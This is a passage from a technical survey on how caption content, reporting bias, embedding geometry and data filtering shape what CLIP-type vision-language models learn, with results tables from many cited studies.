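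Lin and colleagues then painted over the repeated words and measured the images' similarity to their captions with OpenAI's CLIP. The average cosine was 0.299, compared with 0.334 when they painted over randomly placed areas. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of that size changes the ratio between two captions' shares by a factor of about 30.

They also trained models from scratch on different selections of three million LAION-2B pairs. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 image encoder.

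| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| Images without text | 22.8% |
| Images with text | 7.1% |
| Images with text, none of it in the caption | 19.3% |
| Images with text, at least 30% of caption words visible | 3.1% |
| Images with text, all caption words visible | 1.2% |

Text in the images did little harm unless the captions repeated it. When they did, the model could match many pairs by reading the text, and it learned much less about what things look like. Such captions also tend to be short and describe little else in the image, which probably explains part of the drop in visual learning.

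Whether the salience of text is a fault depends on the task. Models trained on images with text were the best at matching a written word to a picture of that word. BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, also benefited on questions that require reading, scoring 19.1 percent after training on images with text and 13.7 percent after training on images without it. On ordinary questions, it scored lower after training on images with text, at 68.9 percent compared with 71.2 percent.

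Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 107 million pairs whose images contained no detected text. The average cosine similarity between a word and a picture of that word was 0.16, compared with 0.32 for OpenAI's model. Their model reached 52.6 percent on ImageNet, compared with 63.3 percent for OpenAI's, which had about four times as many training pairs.

### Richer captions

If incomplete captions make attributes less salient, more detailed captions should help. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (Stone, Soltau and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, tested this with a billion web images. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a new caption for each image, using the image, its alt text and the title of the web page. The median caption grew from 7 words to 57. The researchers also replaced CLIP's text encoder with a pretrained language model, and tested the two changes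 separately.

| Text encoder | Captions | Finding an image from a long description (DOCCI) | Finding an image from a short caption (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | Alt text | 53.5% | 47.8% |
| Trained from scratch | New captions | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Pretrained language model | Alt text | 67.2% | 48.3% |
| Pretrained language model | New captions | 91.6% | 51.9% |

New captions raised accuracy on long descriptions by 22 points, with the images and encoder design unchanged. DOCCI includes sets of images that differ only in details such as pose or background, so the model must have learned to encode more of them. Part of the gain may come from practice with long texts, since accuracy on short captions fell slightly.

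There is weaker evidence that the new captions teach a model which attribute belongs to which object. In one test, ARO, a model must choose which of two captions fits an image, such as "the paved road and the white house" or "the paved house and the white road". OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 63 percent of the time. The new model scored 82 percent before additional training on deliberately wrong captions and 94 percent after it, but a language model given only the two captions also scored 82 percent.

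SugarCrepe, a similar test, is harder to solve from the wording alone. On items where two attributes were swapped, the final model scored 94 percent and an earlier CLIP model scored 62 percent. The final model's score also reflects the additional training, so the difference cannot be attributed to the new captions alone.

The new model also did worse than OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet, scoring 68.4 percent against 76.2 percent. Its score rose to 79.1 percent when half the training data came from a collection with detailed category labels. Captions that describe a whole scene may be less effective for training a model to distinguish similar kinds of object.

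### Captions that make binding necessary

Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, investigated which caption properties prevent a model from binding, or matching attributes to objects. They extended the digit data to images with two digits and examined 100 image-caption pairs from CC-12M by hand to find realistic settings. About 95 percent of the real images showed several objects, but the captions mentioned only about 60 percent of the objects and gave no attribute for most. About 90 percent of the images had an object that stood out. They imitated this in the synthetic captions by always mentioning a digit in the centre, and mentioning it first.

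Small CLIP models trained with these realistic settings did little better than guessing when two digits' attributes were swapped in the caption; their accuracy on colour was 50.5 percent. Accuracy on colour rose to 94.7 percent in the best setting, where every image and caption contained two digits, neither digit stood out, and captions gave an average of 3.5 attributes per digit. With a larger model and larger batches, accuracy was at least 98 percent for all six attributes.

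Gurung and colleagues then changed one property at a time from its best value to its realistic one.

| Training data | Accuracy on colour | Accuracy on size |
|---|---|---|
| Best setting | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| Realistic share of images with two digits | 83.5% | 93.0% |
| Realistic share of captions that mention both | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Realistic number of attributes | 51.4% | 60.3% |
| Realistic share of images with a digit that stands out | 55.7% | 57.5% |

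Either of the last two changes removed most of the ability. If captions mostly describe one prominent object, a model can find the right caption from a list of that object's features, without working out which feature belongs to which object. Training on wrong captions with swapped attributes helped less than better data, raising accuracy on colour to 77 percent at best when the other settings stayed realistic.

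However, binding became worse when captions gave more than about 3.5 attributes per digit. Gurung and colleagues suspect that so many attributes identify an image even when the model doesn't know which object each belongs to, so it again gains little from matching them. They suggest occasionally leaving the most prominent object out of rewritten captions, but have not tested this on photographs.

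## What captions leave unsaid

When people describe pictures, they usually leave out certain kinds of information, such as which object is on the left or what is missing. Researchers call this tendency to omit the obvious or irrelevant "reporting bias". The idea comes from the study of text, where "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe", although breathing is far more common than murder. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that reporting bias explains why vision-language models do badly at spatial relations, counting, negation and order in time.

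### What people have reason to mention

The argument starts from four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 to describe how people cooperate in conversation. Speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have evidence for (quality), keep to what is relevant (relation) and express it clearly (manner).

Someone who photographs a cat beside a dog will usually caption the photo "a cat and a dog". "A cat left of a dog" gives more detail than most readers need, suggests that the position matters, and leaves unclear whose left it means. People use spatial words more readily when one thing is small and movable and the other is not, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster".

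Caption writers often leave out exact counts because counting takes effort and "a group of cats" is enough unless the number matters. If a picture shows a boy throwing a ball, it is too obvious to add that the ball will fall, and a less obvious prediction would be a guess. Writers also have little reason to list what is absent, since every picture lacks countless things. "There are no parrots" would be a baffling caption for a picture of a cat and a dog, unless readers had some reason to expect parrots.

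People decide what to mention based on the question they think they are answering. If a caption is meant to introduce a newly adopted cat, it is useful to say which side of the image the cat is on, but alt text usually doesn't answer that kind of question.

### Counting the missing words

Kamath and colleagues searched several caption datasets for keywords to see how rare this language is. For each kind of language in each dataset, they checked 100 matching captions by hand to see whether the word had the intended meaning and the image showed it. For example, "Jeans under 25 dollars" contains a spatial word but describes no spatial relation. The table compares LAION-2B with COCO, a set of photographs that paid workers captioned.

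| Language | Keywords | LAION-2B, keyword found | LAION-2B, estimated true share | COCO, estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | on top of, under, left of, right of | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| Negation | not, n't | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Temporal | before, after | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Counting | two to ten, 2 to 10 | 8.8% | 1.7% | 10.4% |

These estimates are rough. Checking by hand removes false matches but doesn't find captions that express the same thing in other words, and the negation list leaves out "no" and "without". *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a separate estimate that negation occurs in at most 0.7 percent of pretraining captions, which is still well below the 3.2 percent of LAION captions that contain the word "black".

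Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because 0.1 percent of two billion captions is still two million, and CLIP models recognise many objects after far fewer examples. Kamath and colleagues suggest that these words are also harder to learn. Black shoes and a black horse share a colour, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes that look nothing alike. Captions also tend to add such words after naming the main objects, which are usually enough to pick out the right image in a batch, so the contrastive loss does little to make the model encode the rest. *Know "No" Better* (2025) also reports that the negated captions in CLIP's pretraining data often do not match their images.

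### Four tests

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks, in which a model has to choose the right caption for an image:

- The spatial test has 412 photographs of two household objects, and the captions differ only in "on", "under", "left of" or "right of".
- The counting test has 507 images, each with nine captions that give the number of objects as 2 to 10.
- The negation test has 800 cropped photographs with captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red". Three of the four captions deny an attribute that the object has, and one denies an attribute that it lacks.
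- The temporal test has 200 items, each with one caption that places the scene before an event and one that places it after.

| Model | Spatial | Negation | Counting | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 50.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7% | 28.4% | 48.9% | 74.5% |
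| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 41.3% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 97.0% |

People scored 100 percent on all four. The CLIP models were close to chance on spatial relations and not far above it on temporal ones. They did much better at counting, which fits the larger share of captions that contain numbers. But the counting images came from LAION, so the models may have seen them in training.

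The models scored about 12 percent on negation, where guessing would give 25 percent, so their errors were systematic. A model that recognised every attribute but ignored "not" would always be wrong, because it would score the three captions that name attributes the object has above the correct one. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on negated attributes was roughly 100 percent minus its accuracy on the same attributes without "not".

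LLaVA, Molmo and o1 generate text instead of comparing two embeddings. The commercial general-purpose models in the study, such as o1 and GPT-4o, date from 2024. GPT-4o scored 22.2 percent on negation. Their makers have since released several newer generations, so these scores do not describe current systems.

### More captions of the same kind

If people everywhere omit the same things, collecting more of their captions should not help. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs. The models saw between 3 and 34 billion samples during training, counting repeats. Errors on ImageNet fall steeply as computation increases, but errors on the spatial and temporal tests did not fall, and the error rate on negation stayed at around 87 percent. Counting errors fell, but matching human accuracy would take several orders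 of magnitude more computation.

Kamath and colleagues concede that extrapolating such curves is risky. All 32 models also learned from the same kind of captions with the same kind of loss, so it is unclear whether the captions or the loss keeps the curves flat.

Kamath and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/32 model whose training data included foreign captions translated into English, which earlier work had found to improve classification. Compared with the ordinary ViT-B/32 model, it scored lower on spatial relations (27.4 percent), counting (23.3) and time (51.5). It scored 15.5 percent on negation, 4 points higher but still well below chance. They conclude that speakers of every language omit this information. However, they don't report how often the relevant words appear in the translated captions, and reporting bias can hardly explain a 20-point drop in counting. The two models probably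 differ in other ways too.

### Asking for what people leave out

The best evidence that people omit this information by choice is an experiment that varied only the instructions. Kamath and colleagues paid workers to write captions of at least eight words for the same 100 COCO photographs. The workers received the original instructions for COCO, LLaVA-1.5 or PixMo (the captions behind Molmo), or new ones that asked for all four kinds of language.

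| Language in the caption | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |

With the new instructions, negation rose from 2 captions in 100 to 52, and temporal language from 2 to 44, so neither is too hard to put into words. COCO's instructions discouraged workers from describing the past or future, which partly explains its low temporal count. But the LLaVA and PixMo instructions, which call for counts and positions, produced no more temporal language.

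Workers asked for longer captions still left out some kinds of information. When they had to write at least 50 words per caption under the COCO instructions, half of the 50 captions they wrote contained counts and a fifth contained spatial relations, but none contained negation or temporal language. Rewriting web captions with a language model has a similar limit. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's training text, and a hand check found many wrong counts and positions in it.

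Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to train a model on a large set of captions written to their instructions, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7 percent. The gain is small, and LLaVA is not a CLIP-type model.

### A geometric explanation

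In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) explain some of the same failures without reference to the captions. They assume perfect encoders that can place any image or text anywhere on the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length one, and ask whether any arrangement could do everything the benchmarks require.

Their basic condition is that images lie closer to the names of the things they show than to other names, and that pictures of one object with different attributes lie closer together than pictures of different objects. Three further conditions concern binding, spatial relations and negation. The theorem is that a space which meets the basic condition cannot meet any of the other three. If this is right, no training data could cure the failures as long as a model compares single vectors by their cosine. (Their abstract says that no two of the four abilities are compatible,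 but each proof starts from the basic condition.)

The proof for binding has two steps. First, the best place for a picture of a car and a dog is midway between the vectors for a car and a dog. Second, an attribute can move an object's vector only slightly, because red and blue cars must stay close together, and it moves the vector towards the word for the attribute. A picture of a red car and a blue dog therefore has a vector proportional to

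$$
(1-\delta)(\mathbf{car}+\mathbf{dog}) + p\,\mathbf{red} + q\,\mathbf{blue}
$$

where $\delta$ is small and $p$ and $q$ set how far the colours move the vector. A blue car and a red dog give exactly the same sum, so the space cannot tell the two pictures apart.

In the proof for negation, "not chair" lies directly opposite "chair". "Not chair" and "not penguin" are then as far apart as "chair" and "penguin", even though many pictures fit both negated captions. The proof for spatial relations uses three pictures. The first has the objects in the same positions in the frame as the second, and in the same relation to each other as the third. In the proof, the second and third lie on opposite sides of a common point, so the first cannot be close to both.

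As a remedy, Kang and colleagues keep a vector for every word of the caption and every patch of the image, and compute the cosine between each word and each patch. A small network then scores the resulting grid. For words such as "above" and "not", the grid contains a fixed random row instead of cosines. After training on about 20,000 examples, the network raised accuracy from 30.5 to 63.7 percent on the spatial benchmark and from 41.5 to 48.6 percent on a negation benchmark. The method lost some ability to recognise objects, with accuracy on a data set of flowers falling from 67.7 to 43.7 percent.

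### What the proof assumes

The conditions only require some similarities to be larger than others, but the proofs also assume that each vector sits where it maximises a sum of similarities. The binding proof further assumes that "red" moves the vectors for a car and a dog in exactly the same direction. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, restates the conditions for objects and binding and proves that a single space can meet them. With 512 dimensions, this holds for scenes of up to 256 objects. Any proof that binding is impossible therefore needs an assumption beyond these conditions.

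A simplified version of Lo's construction shows how this works. Give every object, every colour and every pairing of the two its own direction, all at right angles. The vector for a red car is twice the "car" direction plus the "red" direction plus the "red car" direction, scaled to length one. A scene is the sum of its objects' vectors, scaled the same way. Twenty objects and twenty colours need 440 directions, which fit into 512 dimensions. A picture of a red car and a blue dog then has these similarities:

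| Caption | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A red car and a blue dog | 1.00 |
| A blue car and a red dog | 0.83 |
| A car | 0.58 |
| Something red | 0.29 |
| A horse | 0.00 |

The embeddings of pictures of a red car and a blue car have a cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for a red car and a red dog. The object affects similarity more than the colour does, as the basic condition requires, and the model can still tell which colour belongs to which object.

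Lo does not discuss negation, but one extra direction is enough to represent it. "Not chair" can point halfway between this new direction and the opposite of "chair", while all pictures lean slightly towards the new direction. If each picture has a cosine of 0.28 with the new direction, "not chair" has a cosine of −0.48 with a picture of a chair and 0.20 with a picture of a penguin. "Not chair" and "not penguin" have a cosine of 0.5, while "chair" and "penguin" have a cosine of 0. This arrangement meets all of Kang and colleagues' conditions for negation. The spatial contradiction also disappears if the second and third pictures differ from the common point in perpendicular rather than opposite directions, with the first picture between them.

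Binding also works in some trained models. The digit models of Gurung and colleagues, which compared single vectors, reached at least 98 percent. The small models of Uselis and colleagues could bind properties even to objects they had not seen in training.

Kang and colleagues support their theorem with an experiment. After they fine-tuned CLIP on their synthetic examples, it reached 25.5 percent on the spatial benchmark, where chance is 25. But when they replaced the network that scores the grids with a small transformer, the transformer reached only 29.4 percent, given the same grids. Failure to learn from a small training set is therefore weak evidence that the geometry makes success impossible.

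Lo attributes the failure of real models largely to the training objective. Binding helps a model only when it has to compare captions that pair the same words differently. Guessing between two such captions gives a loss of 0.69, so if this happens in one comparison out of 10,000, binding can lower the average loss by only about 0.00007. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, make a similar point about negation. A batch hardly ever contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so a model can do well in training while ignoring "not". This would explain why two million negated captions taught CLIP so little.

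Reporting bias could contribute to all four failures that Kamath and colleagues measured. Kang and colleagues' account covers negation, spatial relations and binding, but they set counting aside and do not discuss time. Both accounts predict that more of the same captions will not help, but they differ on whether better captions can help a model that still compares single vectors.

### Fine-tuning on negated captions

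*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested this by adding negation to the captions of about ten million web images. A language model suggested objects that might have been in each picture, an object detector confirmed that they were absent, and the language model rewrote the caption to mention their absence. One version of the data had three such captions per image. With a second version, the CLIP model was also trained to choose the right caption over three similar but wrong ones.

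They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on each version, and on the original captions as a control. The retrieval columns show how often the right COCO photograph was among the top five results. The last column is for a test in which the model had to choose among four captions that stated what was present or absent.

| Fine-tuning data | Retrieval, ordinary captions | Retrieval, negated captions | Choosing a caption |
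|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and wrong alternatives | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Most of the improvement in retrieval came from fine-tuning itself, whether or not the captions had added negation. Fine-tuning on the original captions lowered accuracy at choosing the correct caption, so the improvement on that task depended on negation. That improvement was largest when training included incorrect captions as alternatives, which fits the argument about the objective. The model compared single vectors throughout, so better data can reduce the failure without changing the geometry.

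However, the fine-tuned model had not learned what "no" means. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models captions such as "no umbrella" and measured how often they ranked a picture without the object above one with it. Guessing would give 50 percent. The original CLIP scored 11.2 percent, and Alhamoud and colleagues' model, trained with the wrong alternatives, scored 12.7 percent. The best of five fine-tuned models scored 19.0 percent.

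The two tests may disagree because a model can often choose the right caption by giving less weight to a negated word than to an affirmed one. For a picture of a dog, "a dog but no cat" then scores higher than "a cat but no dog". But as long as the negated word has any positive weight, a search for "no dog" will still rank pictures of dogs first.

CLIP's text vectors contain information about negation. Alshehri and colleagues split the vector for each negated caption into a part explained by the named object and a remainder. Making the remainder larger raised the score from about 12 to 66 percent. The same change did not help with "neither A nor B" captions, because their remainders pointed towards pictures that contained the objects.

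Sammani and colleagues used 4,000 captions and their negated versions to find a direction in CLIP's text encoder that separates negated captions from ordinary ones. They then shifted the encoder's internal vectors in that direction for 900 simple queries, such as a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier. They used Qwen3-VL, a larger vision-language model, to judge whether the top result showed the right scene without the unwanted object. The share of correct results rose from 44.9 to 54.3 percent, slightly above the 53.1 percent of a CLIP model that Alhamoud and colleagues had fine-tuned on millions of negated captions. The method needed no new image-text pairs and did not change how CLIP compares vectors, but the top result was still wrong for nearly half of the queries.

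## What collection and filtering leave out

Training sets lack the details that captions leave out, as well as the image-text pairs that their builders never collected or later removed. The missing pairs are easier to study than the missing details, because researchers can compare a filtered set with the pool it came from.

Suppose a website in Tehran shows a photograph of the Milad Tower with the tower's Persian name as alt text. A series of rules determines whether a CLIP-type model is trained on this pair.

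### From web page to training set

Public data sets usually start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and leave out any image without alt text. On the home pages of the million most popular websites, 22.1 percent of images have no alt text, and 10.9 percent of the rest have useless text, such as "blank". Hong, Kohno and colleagues cite these figures in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) to explain why builders of data sets filter.

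*LAION-400M* dropped every pair with alt text shorter than five characters or an image file smaller than 5 kilobytes. The text rule removes captions such as "dog" and "Rome" along with much junk. *LAION-400M* also removed duplicates, meaning pairs with the same web address and text. The photograph from Tehran passes all these rules.

LAION-400M's language filter excludes pairs whose captions are not in English. Its successor, described in *LAION-5B* (2022), has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English captions, but many developers train only on the English pairs.

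A similarity filter then uses an existing CLIP model to check whether the text fits the image, and a safety filter looks for sexual, violent or illegal material. Some developers also balance the set by limiting how many pairs can contain the same term. The order of these steps varies, and few data sets use all of them. In DataComp, for example, a public benchmark for methods of selecting training data, the safety filter came before the similarity filter.

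### The similarity threshold

LAION's volunteers computed the cosine similarity between each image and its alt text with OpenAI's CLIP and discarded every pair below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. For the English part of LAION-5B the threshold was 0.28. DataComp's standard filter keeps the top 30 percent of pairs, which means a cutoff of 0.281 with one of OpenAI's models and 0.243 with a larger one, so a threshold can only be interpreted for the model that produced the scores. This step removes most of the data. LAION-5B kept roughly an eighth of about 50 billion candidate pairs.

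Filtering by CLIP score is circular because one CLIP model's scores determine which pairs the next one learns from. For an ideal model, the cosine follows the PMI of image and caption in that model's training data. A threshold on the cosine therefore tests whether a caption was specific to such images in OpenAI's unreleased data. If OpenAI's CLIP has barely learned the name "Cassin's finch", a perfectly captioned photograph of one may get a low score, and the next model will have fewer examples to learn the name from.

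The filter can also pass on the first model's biases. Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP rates an image as more similar to its caption when words from the caption are visible in the image, and the difference is enough to raise the average image of this kind above a threshold of 0.3. The filter therefore probably favours such images, which Lin and colleagues' models learned least from about what things look like.

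Hong and colleagues suggest that a CLIP filter may select data resembling what OpenAI's model learned from. This would make LAION's counts a better stand-in for OpenAI's data. But a model trained on LAION would then not be independent of OpenAI's model, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent models. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how closely the filtered data resembles OpenAI's.

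### What DataComp's filter removed

Hong and colleagues reproduced DataComp's similarity filter on 12.8 million image-text pairs and kept 3.84 million. In a random sample, 35.5 percent of captions were in English, and 48 percent of those passed. Since the overall pass rate was 30 percent, captions in other languages must have passed about 20 percent of the time, and the share of English must have risen to about 57 percent. Spanish, Dutch and French had the next highest pass rates, and most of the national web domains with the lowest rates belonged to non-Western countries. Images of the Milad Tower would have been unlikely to pass even without a language filter. Among English captions alone, the gap between Western and other countries was smaller but sometimes remained.

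To study images of people, the researchers ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and kept the roughly 11,000 with a single face. The software labelled 42.1 percent more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9 percent more after it. The female share therefore fell from about 41 to 38 percent. A second method, which matched faces to portraits of people who had stated their gender, found a smaller difference, with pass rates of 28 percent for men and 25 percent for women.

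Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" also passed less often than captions with other identity words. Hong and colleagues call the general pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups already rare in the raw pool lose the largest share of their pairs. The pattern doesn't hold for every group. Two thirds of the faces matched white portraits, but faces that matched Black portraits passed most often, and faces that matched Asian portraits passed least often.

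These differences are between pairs as they occur on the web, and may not be caused by how the filter scores the people in them. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any category of website, presumably because accurate descriptions help them sell images. If one group appears more often on sites with careful alt text, its pairs will pass more often under any filter that checks whether text and image match. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the excluded pairs are missing from the training set whatever the reason. The labels are also software estimates, which contain errors about gender and race.

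### How a filter can create an association

A filter can produce an association that the raw pool did not contain. For example, a pool might contain 200 images captioned "doctor", 100 of men and 100 of women, among a very large number of other images that are also evenly split. If a filter keeps 60 percent of the male doctors, 40 percent of the female doctors and half of everything else, 60 of the 100 remaining "doctor" images will show men, while the other images will still be about evenly split.

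| | Raw pool | After filtering | PMI with "doctor", raw | PMI with "doctor", filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men captioned "doctor" | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Women captioned "doctor" | 100 | 40 | 0 | −0.22 |

Women make up half of the people in the filtered set but only 40 percent of the doctors. The word "doctor" now appears with images of women 0.8 times as often as chance would predict and with images of men 1.2 times as often. A model trained on the filtered set would learn this difference as readily as any other, and no one could tell from a count of the filtered captions that the filter had caused it.

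The association arises only because the filter keeps female doctors at a different rate from other women. A filter that kept 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women in every occupation would make women rarer throughout the set, but they would be 40 percent of doctors and 40 percent of everyone else, so the PMI would stay at zero. Hong and colleagues' pass rates for faces show that women became rarer, but not that the filter created or strengthened an association.

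Their analysis of captions comes closer. For each common word, they compared the pass rates of captions that also mentioned a woman and captions that also mentioned a man. Captions with words such as "technology", "career" and "person" passed more often when they mentioned a man, and those with words such as "queen" and "girl" passed more often when they mentioned a woman. This kind of difference creates associations. However, they listed the 20 words with the largest gap in each direction, and a word needed only 100 captions to qualify, so some may be there by chance.

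### English captions and cultural coverage

Audits of a filter show which pairs it removes, but measuring the effect on a model requires training one model with those pairs and another without them. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) did this for the language filter, using Google's private collection of web images. They trained SigLIP models on English pairs only, on pairs in all languages, or on the same global pairs with every caption machine-translated into English. Each model processed ten billion pairs, and each result is an average over three models.

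| Test | English pairs only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Naming household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Telling which country a photograph comes from | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption of a COCO photograph | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

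The English-only model labelled a photograph of the Milad Tower as Toronto's CN Tower, while a model trained on all languages identified it correctly. The English-only model also mislabelled São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal. Both wrong labels were for similar-looking landmarks in Canada, where many people write captions in English.

The household objects come from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs taken in homes with different incomes. The English-only model recognised 29.9 percent of the objects in the poorest homes and 62.4 percent in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated global pairs reduced the gap only to 27.4 points, so the language filter is only one of its causes.

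The country test trained a linear probe on image embeddings alone, using up to 25 labelled photographs per country. The English-only model's lower score therefore shows that the language filter affected the image embeddings as well as the ranking of captions. Images with captions in other languages had trained the encoder to represent differences between places, and without them those differences were harder to recover. More labelled photographs might have narrowed the gap.

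ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of Western photographs, and the English-only model scored higher on both. A developer who used only these two benchmarks would conclude that the filter improves the model.

Pouget and colleagues recommend training on translated global pairs first and English pairs last, which they found somewhat improved accuracy on landmarks without lowering it on ImageNet. A model that spent half its training on each scored 45.3 percent on landmarks and 70.7 percent on ImageNet. They also argue that a model that starts on English pairs cannot fully catch up later, but their landmark results suggest that it can, and that the pairs a model saw last mattered most on this test. A model that switched from English to global pairs for the last third of its training reached 49.2 percent on landmarks, about the same as one trained on global pairs throughout, and had a similar ImageNet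 score.

### What quality filters gain and cost

The usual argument for a similarity filter is that much alt text has nothing to do with its image, so training on it wastes computation. DataComp compared many ways of selecting pairs, and the best one included a CLIP filter. In the tests with animals on unusual backgrounds, models trained on strictly filtered data also lost less accuracy than models trained on LAION.

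In their study of 100 billion examples, Wang and colleagues at Google measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of filtering. They built three sets of five billion image-text pairs each: one sampled at random from English pairs, one chosen with OpenAI's CLIP, and one chosen by a filter they had trained on their own web data. They then trained the same SigLIP model on each set.

| Test and amount of training | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Google's own filter |
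|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, after 1 billion examples | 65.3% | 68.8% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet, after 30 billion | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| Landmarks, after 1 billion | 34.5% | 38.9% | 19.1% |
| Landmarks, after 30 billion | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Country of a photograph, after 30 billion | 31.2% | 21.8% | 13.2% |
| Household objects, after 30 billion | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |

The CLIP filter helped most when training was short. Its lead on ImageNet shrank from 3.5 points to 0.4 as training went on, and on landmarks a 4.4-point lead became a 2.2-point deficit. This may be because the filter removes both useless pairs and unusual but informative ones. Skipping the useless pairs helps when training time is limited, but with longer training a model can also learn from the unusual pairs if they are left in.

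Google's own filter did even worse than OpenAI's CLIP on landmarks and countries, so CLIP was not the only source of the problem. But Google's filter did best on household objects, so a filter's effect on "cultural diversity" depends a good deal on how one measures it. Hong and colleagues argue that every filter contains a judgement about which data are good. The table supports a modest version of this claim, that the best filter depends on the test and the training budget.

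Collecting more data recovers some of what is missing. A model trained on 100 billion image-text pairs once each identified the country of a Dollar Street photograph 41.7 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for a model trained on ten billion pairs ten times each. But only the largest companies can train at that scale.

### Safety filters

Some material must be removed for legal and moral reasons, however that affects the balance of the data. LAION-400M's builders used CLIP embeddings to look for illegal content, and LAION-5B came with a classifier for unsafe images. In December 2023, a researcher nevertheless identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and LAION withdrew the data set. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million, that matched lists from child-protection organisations. Removing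 so few links can hardly have changed which concepts are common in the data or which appear together.

Matching against a list finds only material that somebody has already identified. Classifiers can find new material but miss some of it. In a sample of DataComp's pool, which had already gone through a safety filter, Hong and colleagues found that 1 percent of pairs came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as pornographic, violent or extremist. This suggests that the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs contains about 130 million from such websites, and that about 33 million of those would also pass the similarity filter. Most of these pairs may not be explicit themselves, since only about one in twenty of those in the sample had sexually explicit text.

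A broad safety filter can change the balance of the data much more. In 2022, OpenAI described removing violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator, DALL·E 2. According to The Decoder, the filtering made the word "woman" 14 percent less frequent in the captions and "man" 6 percent less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen to about 48 percent of their combined uses. One likely reason for the difference is that women appear more often in sexual images, so the filter also removed more harmless pictures of them by mistake.

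OpenAI later loosened its broad filters for DALL·E 3, partly to keep more images of women. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* names biases the filtering classifier may have learned in training as one possible cause of the imbalance.

### Weighting data and blocking prompts

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting, which means making some of the remaining images count for more in training. If a filter has removed half the dogs and none of the cats, one can double the training loss for each remaining dog, as *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* explains. In general, the weight of a kind of image is

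$$
w = \frac{\text{share before filtering}}{\text{share after filtering}}
$$

In the doctor example, each woman gets a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each man a weight of 50/60, or 0.83. The group of 40 women and the group of 60 men then each count as 50 people, which removes the association. After OpenAI reweighted its data, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1 percent of their original values.

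Reweighting restores proportions but not the variety lost in filtering. The data still has only the same forty photographs of women, and if the filter removed every female surgeon, reweighting cannot restore them. Reweighting to match the raw pool also preserves any imbalance already in that pool.

The gain from repeating rare-language data depends on how much of it is left to repeat. In the 100-billion-pair data set, seven languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Maori, together made up 0.8 percent of the data. Wang and colleagues raised each of them to 1 percent. Accuracy at finding an image from its caption rose from 10.4 to 21.8 percent in Swahili, but only from 0.4 to 3.8 percent in Maori. Maori had made up about 0.001 percent of the data, or roughly a million pairs, so the model must have seen each pair about a thousand times. In the more common languages, average accuracy at matching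 images with captions in either direction fell by only 0.3 points.

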